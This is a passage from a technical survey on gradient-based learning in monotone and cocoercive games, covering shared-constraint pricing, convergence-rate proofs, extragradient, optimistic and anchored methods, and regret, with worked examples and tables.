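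One such mechanism is a price. Paccagnan, Gentile and colleagues (2017), in *Nash and Wardrop equilibria in aggregative games with coupling constraints*, study linear limits and add a coordinator who charges every player the same price λ for its use of the limited resource. Each player can then choose freely from its own set, because its payoff now includes the charge. The coordinator updates the price by

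λ ← max(0, λ + τ·h(x)),

so the price rises when the players break the limit and falls, though never below zero, when there is slack. The resting points are exactly the variational equilibria. To reach a normalized equilibrium with other weights, the coordinator would charge player i λ/r_i.

In Paccagnan's example the shared constraint sets a minimum total, so the charge becomes a reward of λ per unit supplied. At any price λ up to 1, the equilibrium is x = λ and y = 0. Suppose the price starts at zero, τ is 0.5 and the players reach equilibrium before each price change. Player 1 then supplies 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, and the price approaches 1. The players reach the required total only in the limit, so this method does not suit a constraint that must hold at every step.

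If the price changes while the players are still adjusting, the coordinator acts as one more player. The enlarged game is monotone whenever the original is, because the terms that link the price to the actions cancel. But it is never strongly monotone, because the inner product in the monotonicity condition is zero for two joint states that differ only in the price. A convergence proof for strongly monotone games therefore does not automatically apply to the enlarged game.

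### The river-basin game

Kim and Ferris compute two equilibria of a standard test problem in which three firms along a river sell the same product. The market price falls as total output rises, and each firm discharges pollutant in proportion to its output. Two shared limits cap weighted totals of the discharges. The second limit has a shadow price of zero at both equilibria, so the table shows only the first.

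| Firm | Output, variational equilibrium | Shadow price | Output, other equilibrium | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.145 | 0.574 | 0 | 0.804 |
| 2 | 16.028 | 0.574 | 6.473 | 1.504 |
| 3 | 2.726 | 0.574 | 22.281 | 0.459 |

At the variational equilibrium, most of the restriction falls on firm 3, which produces far less than the others even though all three have the same shadow price. At the other equilibrium, firm 1 produces nothing, firm 2 produces about 60 percent less than at the variational equilibrium, and firm 3 produces eight times as much. Total output is 28.8 instead of 39.9. Neither firm 1 nor firm 2 can raise its output alone, because firm 3's discharge takes up the part of the shared limit they would need.

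The shadow prices in the second outcome correspond to weights, relative to firm 2, of about 3.3 for firm 3 and 1.9 for firm 1. Any smaller weight for firm 1 would lead to the same outcome, since a higher shadow price would also keep it from producing. The two outcomes are among infinitely many equilibria, because with three firms and one binding limit, the set of equilibria typically has two dimensions.

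### The choice of weights

Kim and Ferris interpret equal shadow prices as equal marginal values for the shared resource. In the river game's second equilibrium, firm 2 would pay up to 1.504 per unit for a little more room under the limit, and firm 3 would give up that room for anything above 0.459 per unit. If the firms could trade permits, both could gain from trading, ignoring the effect on the market price. At the variational equilibrium, their marginal values are equal, so they have no such reason to trade.

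Equal weights also let the coordinator announce one price to everybody without knowing anyone's payoff. They reduce the problem to a variational inequality over a fixed set, whereas the full set of generalized equilibria requires a quasi-variational inequality, in which the set depends on the solution. Facchinei and Kanzow describe the theory of quasi-variational inequalities as far less advanced.

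They also call variational equilibria "more socially stable" than the others. At any generalized equilibrium, no player can gain by moving alone. At a variational equilibrium, if the players move together, their first-order gains from their own moves also add up to zero or less, even if one makes room for another under the shared constraint. But this sum leaves out the effects of each player's move on the others' payoffs, which can be large. In Paccagnan's example, the variational equilibrium (1, 0) has the lowest total payoff of any equilibrium, −0.5. The highest, −1/3, is at (2/3, 1/3), which requires weights of 4 to 1.

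Paccagnan and colleagues defend equal weights for games in which players affect one another only through their average action. They argue that since every player contributes equally to the average, the burden of the limit should be split equally too. Equal weights give every player the same multiplier on the shared constraint, but the players can still sacrifice different amounts. In Paccagnan's example, which is a game of this kind, player 1 supplies the whole unit and player 2 supplies nothing.

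The equilibrium that equal weights select also depends on the units in which each player measures its payoff. Facchinei and Kanzow give an example with payoffs −(x − 1)² and −(y − 1/2)² and the shared constraint x + y ≤ 1. Player 1 prefers x = 1 and player 2 prefers y = 1/2. At the variational equilibrium, (3/4, 1/4), each gives up 1/4. Doubling player 2's payoff doesn't change its preferences or the set of generalized equilibria, but it moves the variational equilibrium to (2/3, 1/3), where player 2 gives up half as much as player 1. Anyone applying equal weights therefore has to decide first how to compare the players' payoffs, and a player can gain by overstating the scale of its own.

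Equal weights sometimes leave many equilibria. In one of Shikhman's examples, two players each want as much as possible of a single unit, and player 1's share x must be at least as large as player 2's share y. The payoffs are x and y, so both shadow prices are 1 at every division in which player 1 has more than half and player 2 has something. All of these divisions are variational equilibria. If the payoffs become x − εx²/2 and y − εy², only (2/3, 1/3) remains, however small ε is, so a tiny change in the payoffs can determine how the unit is divided.

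At a normalized equilibrium, no player can gain by deviating alone, whatever it thinks of the weights. The players disagree about how to get there. At (0.6, 0.4) in Paccagnan's example, player 1 earns 0.06, and moving to the variational equilibrium would reduce this to −0.5. Player 1 has no reason to move if the price is only used in the algorithm and never paid. If the coordinator pays player 1 the price of 1 per unit, it ends up with 0.5 and is willing to move, but someone has to fund the payment.

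The difficulty disappears when one party controls every player. Facchinei and Kanzow describe engineers who divide transmission power among telephone wires by computing a generalized equilibrium in which each wire is a player. The wires have no interests, so the engineers can use whatever rule gives good service.

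## Strong monotonicity, cocoercivity and the speed of convergence

Rosen's stability theorem covers only infinitely small steps and gives no rate of convergence. The step size the players can use and the number of steps they need depend on two constants of the game. The strong monotonicity constant μ measures the pull towards equilibrium. The Lipschitz constant L of F limits how fast the gradients change as the players move, so that |F(x) − F(y)| ≤ L|x − y| for all joint actions x and y.

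### The contraction proof

Let T(x) = Π[x − ηF(x)] be the joint action after one round of gradient play from x. We compare one round from x with one round from y.

1. Projection never increases distances, so |T(x) − T(y)|² ≤ |x − y − η(F(x) − F(y))|².
2. The right side expands to |x − y|² − 2η(F(x) − F(y))·(x − y) + η²|F(x) − F(y)|².
3. By strong monotonicity, the middle term is at most −2ημ|x − y|². By the Lipschitz condition, the last term is at most η²L²|x − y|².

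Together, these give

|T(x) − T(y)|² ≤ (1 − 2ημ + η²L²)|x − y|².

T leaves an equilibrium x* unchanged, so setting y = x* shows that each round multiplies the squared distance to equilibrium by at most 1 − 2ημ + η²L². This factor is below 1 when η < 2μ/L². It is smallest at η = μ/L², where it equals 1 − μ²/L².

The inequality also implies that the equilibrium exists and is unique. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a map that shrinks all distances on a closed set by a fixed factor has exactly one fixed point. Unlike Rosen's existence proof, this argument does not require bounded action sets.

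The game's condition number is κ = L/μ, which is always at least 1. With the best step size, the squared distance to the equilibrium after k rounds is at most (1 − 1/κ²)^k ≤ e^(−k/κ²) times its starting value. So κ²·log(1/ε) rounds are enough to reduce the squared distance to a fraction ε of its starting value. Tatarenko, Shi and Nedić (2018), in *Geometric Convergence of Gradient Play Algorithms for Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking*, take the same rate from earlier work on variational inequalities.

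In the game (1, 3, −3), μ = 1 and L = √10. The formulas give a step limit of 0.2, a best step of 0.1 and a factor of 0.9, which are the values found earlier. The bound is exact because F(z)·z = |z|² and |F(z)|² = 10|z|² at every point, so both inequalities in step 3 hold with equality. With κ² = 10, the formula gives an upper bound of 139 rounds for a millionfold reduction in squared distance, and the players need 132.

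The proof also covers games that need unequal weights, if the distance uses the same weights. The game (1, 4, −0.2) is not monotone, but if player 2 measures its action in units √20 times smaller, the cross-effects 4 and −0.2 become 0.894 and −0.894. In these units μ = 1 and L² = 1.8, so a step of 0.1 gives a factor of 1 − 0.2 + 0.018 = 0.818, which matches the factor for the weighted distance in the earlier example.

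### Why rotation slows play down

Gradient play usually needs far more rounds than minimising a single function with the same μ and L. The game (1, 0.5, 0.5) is an exception because it has a potential, so playing it amounts to minimising one function. Here μ = 0.5 and L = 1.5, so the general formulas guarantee convergence only for steps up to 0.44, and at best they guarantee that the squared distance to the equilibrium shrinks by a factor of 0.89 each round. Gradient play actually converges in this game for every step below 4/3, and with a step of 1 the factor is 0.25.

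The eigenvalues of the game Jacobian explain the difference. In a quadratic game without constraints, one round multiplies the part of play along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ. *When is Momentum Extragradient Optimal?* (2022) describes the constraints on λ: strong monotonicity gives a lower bound on its real part, and the Lipschitz condition gives an upper bound on its size. In minimisation every λ is a positive real number. In games λ can be complex, and for λ = p + iq,

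|1 − ηλ|² = 1 − 2ηp + η²(p² + q²).

The rotation q appears only in the last term, so it adds overshoot without adding any pull towards the equilibrium. In (1, 3, −3), a player pair at distance 1 from equilibrium faces a gradient of length √10, with a component of 1 towards the equilibrium and a component of 3 sideways, perpendicular to that direction. A sideways step always takes the players farther from the equilibrium. They can keep this error small only by taking small steps, which also reduce their progress inward.

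The number of rounds needed grows quickly with κ. Suppose μ = 1 and L = 100, and the players want to reduce their distance from equilibrium to a thousandth of its initial value. If F is the gradient of a convex function, gradient play with the best fixed step takes at most 346 rounds. In the game (1, b, −b) with b close to 100, it takes about 138,000.

Extrapolation recovers much of this loss. In the extragradient method, players make a trial step, compute their gradients there, return to where they were and take the real step with the new gradients:

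x′ = x − ηF(x), then x ← x − ηF(x′).

In the extragradient method, the trial point lies further round the circle, so a step from the starting point using the gradient there heads more directly towards the equilibrium. In (1, 3, −3) with η = 0.2, ordinary gradient play orbits forever, but each extragradient round multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by 0.36. Each extragradient round takes two gradient computations, the same as two ordinary rounds, which multiply the squared distance by 0.81 at best. *A Tight and Unified Analysis of Gradient-Based Methods* (2019) proves that extragradient converges geometrically even in bilinear games, where μ = 0.

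Tatarenko and colleagues also describe an accelerated method whose error shrinks like e^(−k/(κ+1)) instead of e^(−k/κ²), up to a constant factor. With κ = 100, the exponent falls by 1/101 per round instead of 1/10,000. The guarantee is for a weighted average of the points visited, not for the last one, but the weights grow by a factor of 1 + 1/κ each round, so the average depends mostly on recent points. The players must know μ and L.

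*Linear Lower Bounds and Conditioning of Differentiable Games* (2019) shows that such gains are limited, by proving a lower bound on the number of rounds that a broad class of gradient-based methods needs in two-player games. It also suggests that games are easier when all the eigenvalues of the Jacobian lie at similar distances from zero. Both eigenvalues of (1, 3, −3) have absolute value √10, which is consistent with the success of extrapolation there.

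### Cocoercivity

Strong monotonicity requires a pull between every two distinct joint actions. Cocoercivity requires one only where the gradients differ. For some β > 0,

(F(x) − F(y))·(x − y) ≥ β|F(x) − F(y)|² for all x and y.

Lin and colleagues introduced the class of cocoercive games, which includes every strongly monotone game with a Lipschitz F. In such a game the left side is at least μ|x − y|², and |x − y|² is at least |F(x) − F(y)|²/L², so the cocoercivity condition holds with β = μ/L². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality also shows that F is Lipschitz with L = 1/β in any cocoercive game.

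The true β can be larger than μ/L². *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Learning in Co-coercive Games* notes that a potential game has β = 1/L if its potential is concave and has an L-Lipschitz gradient. For the game (1, 0.5, 0.5), this gives β = 2/3 instead of 2/9. For (1, 3, −3), β is exactly μ/L² = 0.1. Steps below 2β are safe, as proved below, and 2β equals the exact step limit in both games, 4/3 and 0.2 respectively.

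Cocoercive games can have many equilibria. In the game (1, 1, 1), F = (x + y, x + y), so cocoercivity holds with β = 1/2 and every point with x + y = 0 is an equilibrium. Each round changes both actions by the same amount, so x − y stays constant. Gradient play therefore converges to (0.5, −0.5) from (1, 0), but to (−0.5, 0.5) from (0, 1).

If F is cocoercive, the gradients are the same at every equilibrium, even with constraints. For equilibria x* and y*, adding their variational inequalities gives (F(x*) − F(y*))·(x* − y*) ≤ 0. By cocoercivity, the left side is at least a positive multiple of ‖F(x*) − F(y*)‖², so F(x*) = F(y*).

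Pure rotation is impossible in a cocoercive game. In the game (0, 1, −1), the product on the left is always zero although the gradients differ, so no positive β satisfies the inequality. In (a, b, −b), the largest valid β is a/(a² + b²), which goes to zero as the players' own curvature a goes to zero. The quartic game that satisfied Rosen's condition but failed his Jacobian test is not cocoercive, because its Jacobian at the origin is a pure rotation. Strict monotonicity therefore does not imply cocoercivity. The reverse implication also fails, because the game (1, 1, 1) is cocoercive but not strictly monotone.

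Cocoercivity is also not necessary for convergence: the earlier game u_1 = −x²/2 − xy, u_2 = xy converges without it.

### Convergence for steps below 2β

Take a cocoercive game without constraints that has an equilibrium x*, so that F(x*) = 0. Substituting the cocoercivity condition into the expansion from the contraction proof gives

|x_{k+1} − x*|² ≤ |x_k − x*|² − η(2β − η)|F(x_k)|².

1. If η < 2β, the players never move away from any equilibrium, so their actions stay in a bounded region.
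2. Adding the inequality over all rounds shows that the squared gradients |F(x_k)|² have a finite sum, at most |x_0 − x*|²/(η(2β − η)). Hence F(x_k) goes to zero.
3. Because the actions stay bounded, they come arbitrarily close to some point x̂ infinitely often. By continuity F(x̂) = 0, so x̂ is an equilibrium.
4. The distance to x̂ never increases, and it becomes arbitrarily small, so the players converge to x̂.

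With constraints, the proof uses F(x_k) − F(x*) instead of F(x_k), and it also needs the projection inequality |Πa − Πb|² ≤ |a − b|² − |(a − Πa) − (b − Πb)|². Including the extra term in the sum shows that the players' moves shrink to zero, so x̂ is a fixed point of gradient play and therefore an equilibrium.

The proof also gives a rate. As Tamizholi, Chandak and Singh (2026), in *Optimal Last-Iterate Bounds for Nonexpansive Stochastic Approximation*, show, a round with η ≤ 2β never increases the distance between two joint actions. Applied to x_k and x_{k+1}, this means that no move is longer than the one before. Without constraints each move has length η|F(x_k)|, so the gradient never grows. The last squared gradient is then at most the average of all of them, and with η = β,

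|F(x_k)|² ≤ |x_0 − x*|²/(β²(k + 1)).

Lin and colleagues prove that, for steps up to β, the squared gradient in any single game eventually shrinks faster than 1/k. This follows because the sum in step 2 is finite, so the total over rounds k to 2k tends to zero. But no rate faster than 1/k holds uniformly for all games with the same β. For example, the games (1 − cos θ, sin θ, −sin θ) all have β = 1/2. For each large k, there is a θ for which players who start at distance 1 and use η = 1/2 have a squared gradient of about 1.5/k after k rounds. Tamizholi and colleagues build their lower bounds from rotations of this kind.

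Players may not know β, so Lin and colleagues set the step to 1/√(c + G), where G is the sum of past squared gradients and c grows by a fixed factor whenever the gradient gets longer. This rule also makes the squared gradient shrink faster than 1/k. However, it uses the length of the whole vector F, so the players must pool their gradients' lengths and agree on a common step.

### Noise in cocoercive games

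Lin and colleagues also study unbiased gradient estimates whose expected squared error is at most τ|F(x)|², so the error vanishes as play approaches equilibrium. Tamizholi and colleagues give an example. In each round, every player moves with probability q, independently of the others, and multiplies its exact gradient by 1/q to keep the estimate unbiased. The expected squared error is (1/q − 1)|F(x)|².

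Under this kind of noise, Lin and colleagues prove that gradient play with a fixed step size below β/(1 + τ) still converges to the set of equilibria with probability one. Their last-iterate rate also requires τ to shrink over time. If τ shrinks like 1/√k, so does the expected squared gradient. Players who move at random with a fixed probability don't meet this requirement.

Measurement errors usually don't vanish at equilibrium. *Last-Iterate Guarantees* covers this case for plain gradient play without constraints, assuming that an equilibrium exists. The errors must have mean zero given the past, and their expected squared size may grow with the actions x, up to σ²(1 + |x|²). The step sizes shrink like k^(−b), with b between 1/2 and 1.

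Under these assumptions, play approaches the set of equilibria with probability one. The last-iterate bound on the expected squared gradient is best at b = 2/3, where it is of order log(k)/k^(1/3). The proof subtracts a running average of past errors from the players' actions. The adjusted actions change smoothly enough to compare gradients in consecutive rounds.

Tamizholi and colleagues improve the exponent from 1/3 to almost 1/2. Their proof starts a second, noise-free run from the point the players have reached halfway through. Its gradient never grows, and the noise added after the halfway point limits how far the real run can depart from it. In their results for the three kinds of noise, ε is any small positive number:

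| Expected squared error at most | Best steps shrink like | Expected squared gradient shrinks like |
|---|---|---|
| A multiple of \|F(x)\|² | k^(−ε) | 1/k^(1−ε) |
| A constant | 1/√k | log²(k)/√k |
| A multiple of 1 + \|x\|² | k^(−1/2−ε) | 1/k^(1/2−ε) |

The first row requires only that τ be bounded, so it covers players who move at random. For each choice of steps considered, the bounds are optimal up to logarithmic factors. The authors say they used two language models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to strengthen the upper bounds and construct the worst-case examples, and that they checked the results themselves.

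The steps in the last row must shrink faster than 1/√k, and one of these examples shows why. In game terms, player 1 is indifferent about its own action, player 2 wants to play zero, and the noise in both gradients is proportional to player 1's action. Nothing pulls player 1's action back towards zero, so its mean square grows by a factor of the form 1 + Cη² in every round. If the squared steps have an infinite sum, this mean square grows without limit. Player 2's mean squared gradient also grows without limit if the steps shrink more slowly than 1/√k. The growth comes from rare runs in which player 1's action becomes huge, so a typical run may still converge.

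### The weak-coupling test

Computing μ exactly requires knowing how every payoff depends on every action. A cruder test uses only two numbers. Suppose that each player's marginal payoff falls at a rate of at least m as the player raises its own action, and changes by at most ℓ times the distance that the others move. Let d = x − y, with d_i for player i's part and d_−i for the rest. Then

(F(x) − F(y))·(x − y) ≥ Σ(m|d_i|² − ℓ|d_i||d_−i|) ≥ (m − ℓ√(N − 1))|d|².

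The second inequality follows from Cauchy–Schwarz, because each |d_i|² appears in N − 1 of the terms |d_−i|². The game is therefore strongly monotone if m > ℓ√(N − 1), that is, if each player's own curvature outweighs the cross-effects. Tatarenko and colleagues use the same inequality with μ in place of m, as described below.

If each player's action is a single number and affects every other player's marginal payoff at a rate of up to c, then ℓ = c√(N − 1) and the test becomes m > c(N − 1). Each new player reduces the margin, m − c(N − 1), by c. With m = 1 and c = 0.1, the test is met only with ten players or fewer.

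Fewer or weaker links between players slow this loss. If each player affects, and is affected by, at most D others, then m > cD is enough for any number of players. If players respond to the average of the others' actions instead of the total, each link weakens as players join, and the margin need not shrink.

The test assumes that the cross-effects have the worst possible signs. With m = 1 and c = 1/2, it fails for three or more players. If every player's action makes the others want to raise theirs, the game does stop being strongly monotone at three players, and gradient play diverges at four. But the game is strongly monotone for any number of players if every action makes the others want to lower theirs, as in the textbook oligopoly.

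Adding players can require smaller steps even when the game remains cocoercive. *Last-Iterate Guarantees* gives an example in which each player gains φ per unit of its own action and loses γS²/2, where S is the total of all actions. Any actions that sum to φ/γ form an equilibrium, and the game is cocoercive with β = 1/(γN). Each round multiplies the gap between S and φ/γ by 1 − ηγN, because all N players correct the same gap at once. If each player's payoff formula and step size stay fixed, with γ = 1 and η = 0.1, play converges with up to 19 players. Unless S starts at φ/γ, it alternates between two values forever with 20 players, and its swings grow with 21.

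### Players who see only their neighbours

Until now, each player has computed its gradient at the others' true actions. Tatarenko and colleagues suppose instead that players exchange messages only with their neighbours in a connected communication graph. Each player keeps a list with its own actual action and its estimates of everyone else's. Let X be the table whose i-th row is player i's list. One round of play is

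X ← Π[X − η((I − W)X + αG(X))].

The matrix W contains the weights that players give to their own and their neighbours' lists, so the term (I − W)X moves neighbouring lists towards each other. G(X) is a diagonal matrix containing each player's own entry of F, computed from that player's list. α > 0 sets the strength of the gradient steps relative to the averaging. A player's action follows its gradient but also moves towards its neighbours' outdated estimates of that action. The lists stop changing only when they all agree, and the common list is then a Nash equilibrium.

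Play still converges geometrically if F is Lipschitz and the game is strongly monotone relative to its equilibrium, meaning that (F(x) − F(x*))·(x − x*) ≥ μ‖x − x*‖² for every feasible x, where F(x*) = 0 if x* is unconstrained. But α must be small enough for the lists to nearly agree before the actions change much. With the settings Tatarenko and colleagues suggest, the monotonicity constant of the enlarged problem is of order (μ/(NL))³ for a given level of connectivity. The bound on the number of rounds grows with the square of that problem's condition number, and therefore like (NL/μ)⁶. This is a worst-case bound, and actual play may converge much faster.

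The accelerated method of Tatarenko and colleagues requires strong monotonicity between every two tables of estimates, not just between each table and the equilibrium. This is harder to guarantee because each player computes its gradient at its own list of estimated actions, so the rows of the Jacobian come from different points. It is then not enough for the full Jacobian to be well behaved at each single point. Weak coupling helps because it limits each row separately, so they assume μ > ℓ√(N − 1).

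However, their accompanying limit on α is too high. For example, if two players have own curvature 1.99 and cross-effects −0.99, then μ = 1 and ℓ = 0.99, and with all averaging weights equal to 1/2, the stated conditions allow α = 3. But for the table of zeros and the table in which both players play 1 and each believes that the other plays 3, the product that strong monotonicity requires to be positive is 4 − 5.88 = −1.88. A smaller α restores strong monotonicity but slows play.

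## Games that are monotone but not strictly so

The contraction proof relies on a pull towards equilibrium, and in a merely monotone game that pull can be zero. Every two-player zero-sum game in which the players choose probabilities is monotone but not strictly so. The same is true of every zero-sum polymatrix game, in which players on a network play a separate two-player game with each neighbour and all payoffs sum to zero. The game between players and a price-setting coordinator, from the section on shared constraints, is another example when the original game is monotone.

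In the game (0, 1, −1), a step of size η multiplies the players' distance from equilibrium by √(1 + η²), so no schedule of step sizes brings them closer. If the squares of the step sizes have a finite sum, the distance levels off at a positive value. If the step sizes also have an infinite sum, the players keep circling at that distance.

With the shrinking steps just described, the average of play, with each round weighted by its step size, converges to equilibrium even though the players never stop circling. Adding up the updates gives z_0 − z_T = Σ η_kF(z_k). Because F is linear and preserves lengths in this game, the weighted average is exactly |z_0 − z_T|/Σ η_k away from equilibrium. The numerator stays bounded while the denominator grows without limit, so this distance goes to zero.

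### The equilibria form a convex set

A merely monotone game can have many equilibria, but Gadjov and Pavel and Gao and Pavel both note that they form a convex set. This follows from a second description of equilibrium. In a monotone concave game with separate action sets, an allowed x* is an equilibrium exactly when

F(x)·(x − x*) ≥ 0 for every allowed x.

Unlike the variational inequality, this condition evaluates F at x instead of at x*.

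1. If x* is an equilibrium, monotonicity gives F(x)·(x − x*) ≥ F(x*)·(x − x*) ≥ 0.
2. Conversely, suppose the condition holds. For any allowed y, apply it at x = x* + t(y − x*) and divide by t. As t goes to zero, continuity gives F(x*)·(y − x*) ≥ 0.

For each fixed x, the condition is linear in x*, so the points x* that satisfy it form a half-space or the whole space. The equilibria are the allowed points that lie in all of these convex sets, so they also form a convex set. Without monotonicity, the set of equilibria may not be convex. For example, when both players of the game (1, 2, 2) must stay between −1 and 1, the only equilibria are the origin and the corners (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

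### The extragradient step

The extragradient method, with its trial step before each real one, converges even in bilinear games, and (0, 1, −1) shows why. Applying F twice reverses a vector in this game, so the gradient at the trial point z − ηF(z) is F(z) + ηz. The extra ηz is the pull towards equilibrium that F(z) lacks. The real step ends at (1 − η²)z − ηF(z), and since F(z) is perpendicular to z and equally long, the squared distance shrinks by the factor

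(1 − η²)² + η² = 1 − η² + η⁴.

This is below 1 for every η < 1, and lowest at η = 1/√2, where it is 0.75.

The same thing happens in any monotone game with a Lipschitz F. In a game without constraints, let x′ be the trial point and x⁺ the point after the real step.

1. Expanding the square gives |x⁺ − x*|² = |x − x*|² − 2ηF(x′)·(x − x*) + η²|F(x′)|².
2. Since x − x* = (x′ − x*) + ηF(x), and F(x′)·(x′ − x*) ≥ 0 by the condition above, the middle term is at most −2η²F(x′)·F(x).
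3. The last two terms together are then at most −η²|F(x)|² + η²|F(x′) − F(x)|². By the Lipschitz condition, the second part of this is at most η⁴L²|F(x)|².

So |x⁺ − x*|² ≤ |x − x*|² − η²(1 − η²L²)|F(x)|². For η < 1/L, this has the same form as the inequality for cocoercive games, and the same argument shows that the players converge to an equilibrium.

### The optimistic step

The optimistic method, which Popov proposed in 1980, needs only one gradient per round:

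x_{t+1} = x_t − η[2F(x_t) − F(x_{t−1})].

The bracketed term, the current gradient plus its change since the previous round, is a forecast of the next gradient. In (0, 1, −1) with η < 1/2, the squared distance is eventually multiplied by (1 + √(1 − 4η²))/2 each round. At η = 0.1 the factor is 0.9899, compared with 0.9901 for extragradient, which computes twice as many gradients.

Optimism also helps in some games that are not monotone. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*, study finite games that have an equilibrium x′ in which every move has positive probability. This equilibrium satisfies F_r(x)·(x − x′) = 0 at every x for some fixed positive player weights. The set of equilibria can be non-convex. The paper considers follow-the-regularized-leader, a family of rules related to gradient play. Under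 a mild further condition, an optimistic version converges geometrically. When the players' losses come from pairwise interactions, the ordinary version moves away from equilibrium geometrically.

### Regularizing and re-centring

A third repair subtracts τ|x_i − c_i|²/2 from each player's payoff, where c is a chosen centre and τ > 0. The pseudo-gradient becomes F(x) + τ(x − c), which is strongly monotone with μ = τ, so ordinary gradient play converges if the step is small enough, but to the equilibrium of the altered game. For (0, 1, −1) with c = (1, 0) and τ = 0.1, that equilibrium is about (0.01, 0.1) instead of the origin.

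One way to remove this bias is to reduce τ gradually. As τ goes to zero, the altered equilibrium x_τ approaches the original equilibrium nearest to c. To see why, take any original equilibrium x*. The variational inequality of the altered game gives

(F(x_τ) + τ(x_τ − c))·(x* − x_τ) ≥ 0.

The F term is at most zero, so (x_τ − c)·(x* − x_τ) ≥ 0. This inequality also holds in the limit, so the limit point is the equilibrium nearest to c. Only one equilibrium is nearest to c because the equilibria form a closed convex set.

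The other way is to keep τ fixed and move the centre to the altered equilibrium, again and again. In the example, each move of the centre reduces its distance from the true equilibrium to about a tenth. Gadjov and Pavel object that this means solving a whole problem at each move, while reducing τ requires shrinking steps and is very slow. In their own method, Heavy Anchor, the centre follows the players continuously:

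dx/dt = −F(x) − β(x − c), dc/dt = α(x − c).

Without constraints, this method converges to the set of equilibria for all positive α and β. The proof uses |x − x*|²/2 + β|c − x*|²/(2α), which falls at the rate F(x)·(x − x*) + β|x − c|². The second term acts as friction whenever the players move away from their recent positions. In discrete time, one choice of α and β gives exactly the optimistic step.

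Anchored methods keep the centre at the players' first action and reduce its pull on a fixed schedule. Cai and Zheng (2023), in *Doubly Optimal No-Regret Learning in Monotone Games*, combine this with optimism. In round t, the players play

p_t = Π[x_t − ηF(p_{t−1}) + (x_1 − x_t)/(t + 1)],

and then compute x_{t+1} by the same formula with F(p_t) in place of F(p_{t−1}).

### How fast the last iterate converges

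For games on bounded sets, the rates below apply to the gap, an upper bound on the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone. For unconstrained games, the rates apply to the length of F. They do not apply to the distance to equilibrium.

In *Tight last-iterate convergence rates for no-regret learning in multi-player games*, Golowich, Pattathil and Daskalakis (2020) proved a rate of order 1/√T for the optimistic method with a constant step. They assumed unconstrained actions, exact gradients, and a monotone, Lipschitz F with a Lipschitz Jacobian. In *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm*, Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng (2022) proved the same rate for extragradient and optimistic steps, without the condition on the Jacobian and for any closed convex set of actions.

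Constraints complicate the proof because the usual measures of progress can rise between rounds, even in a bilinear game. Cai and colleagues use the tangent residual, which is the length of F after removing the part that the constraints cancel, and show that it never rises under extragradient. They found their first proof by computer search, and it used a polynomial identity of degree 8 in 27 variables, but they later found a simpler proof.

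Golowich and colleagues also show that no method that applies a fixed linear formula to a fixed number of past points can guarantee a rate better than 1/√T across all games with the same L. Individual games can still converge faster, as (0, 1, −1) does geometrically. But for any large T, the players in (0, b, −b) with b = 1/(η√T) affect each other so weakly that T extragradient or optimistic rounds reduce their distance to equilibrium by only about 40 percent. The length of F is then about 0.61/(η√T).

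Anchoring improves the worst case to order 1/T. On sets of diameter D, with a step of 1/(3L), Cai and Zheng bound the tangent residual by 165LD/T. No gradient-based method can guarantee a better order for all monotone games with a Lipschitz F. The improvement differs between games. The table gives the distance from equilibrium in two games, for players who start at distance 1 and use η = 1/3.

| Method | (0, 1, −1), 100 rounds | (0, 0.01, −0.01), 10,000 rounds |
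|---|---|---|
| Gradient play | 194 | 1.06 |
| Extragradient | 0.006 | 0.95 |
| Optimistic | 0.001 | 0.95 |
| Optimistic with anchor | 0.03 | 0.05 |

In the first game, the anchor slows the players down. In the second, the players circle so slowly that optimism barely shrinks the circle. Anchored players do well in the second game because, when F is linear and there are no constraints, their actions are close to the running average of the path they would follow without an anchor. That average gets near the centre long before the path does.

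An anchor also works without optimism. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Anchored Gradient Descent*, study the rule

x_{t+1} = Π[x_t − η_tF(x_t) + β_t(x_0 − x_t)],

with η_t = 1/(L√(t + γ)), β_t = γ/(t + γ) and γ ≥ 2. They prove a rate of order 1/√T on any closed convex set. This is gradient play with shrinking steps and a fading pull towards the first action.

### Regret against arbitrary opponents

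A player may not know whether the others use the same method, so the method's performance against arbitrary opponents also matters. Extragradient does badly by this standard. If players can obtain gradients only by playing, they must alternate between their current action and the trial action. Suppose a player starts at 0 on the interval from −1 to 1, and its payoff is its action in odd rounds and zero in even rounds. It plays 0 in each odd round, then plays a trial action in the next round, finds a zero gradient there and returns to 0. Its total payoff over T rounds is zero, whereas always playing 1 would have earned T/2, so its regret grows in proportion to T.

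The optimistic method avoids this problem and can achieve the best possible regret, of order √T, but only if its steps shrink, while the last-iterate rates use a constant step. Cai and Zheng resolve this conflict by having each player add up the squared changes in its own gradient from round to round. The player keeps its step fixed unless this sum exceeds a known constant, and then starts shrinking it. If everyone uses the method in a monotone game, the sum stays below the constant. Each player needs upper bounds on L and D but no communication with the others.

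For an anchored gradient step with step size η_t and pull β_t, the standard regret calculation on a bounded set with bounded gradients gives a bound of order

1/η_T + Σ η_t + Σ β_t/η_t.

The terms in the regret bound come from slow steps, overshoot and the pull of the anchor. With the 2026 schedule, each term is of order √T, so the rule using that schedule also has low regret.

| Method | New gradients per round | Last-iterate rate, exact gradients | Regret of order √T |
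|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient play | 1 | None | Yes, with shrinking steps |
| Extragradient | 2 | 1/√T | No |
| Optimistic | 1 | 1/√T | Yes, with shrinking steps |
| Anchored gradient | 1 | 1/√T | Yes |
| Extragradient with anchor | 2 | 1/T | No |
| Optimistic with anchor | 1 | 1/T | Yes, with adaptive steps |

### Noise and an unknown horizon

With noisy gradients, convergence can be faster if the players know in advance how many rounds they will play, because they can choose one fixed regularizer to suit that number. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Loop Stochastic Methods for Constrained Convex-Concave Minimax Problems* (Zheng, Li and So, 2026) adds a small regularizer to extragradient and optimistic steps in two-player zero-sum games. When the noise has bounded variance, the gap shrinks like T^(−1/4) for a known horizon T. For an unknown horizon, the paper reduces the regularizer over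 time, and the rate with constraints drops to T^(−1/5). Ito, Tsuchiya and colleagues found the same difference in parallel work on monotone games.

*Improving the Last-Iterate Guarantees of Anytime Algorithms for Stochastic Monotone Variational Inequalities* removes it. The paper uses the anchored gradient step with noisy gradients, β_t of order 1/t and η_t of order t^(−3/4). To see roughly where the exponent comes from, suppose the steps shrink like t^(−p).

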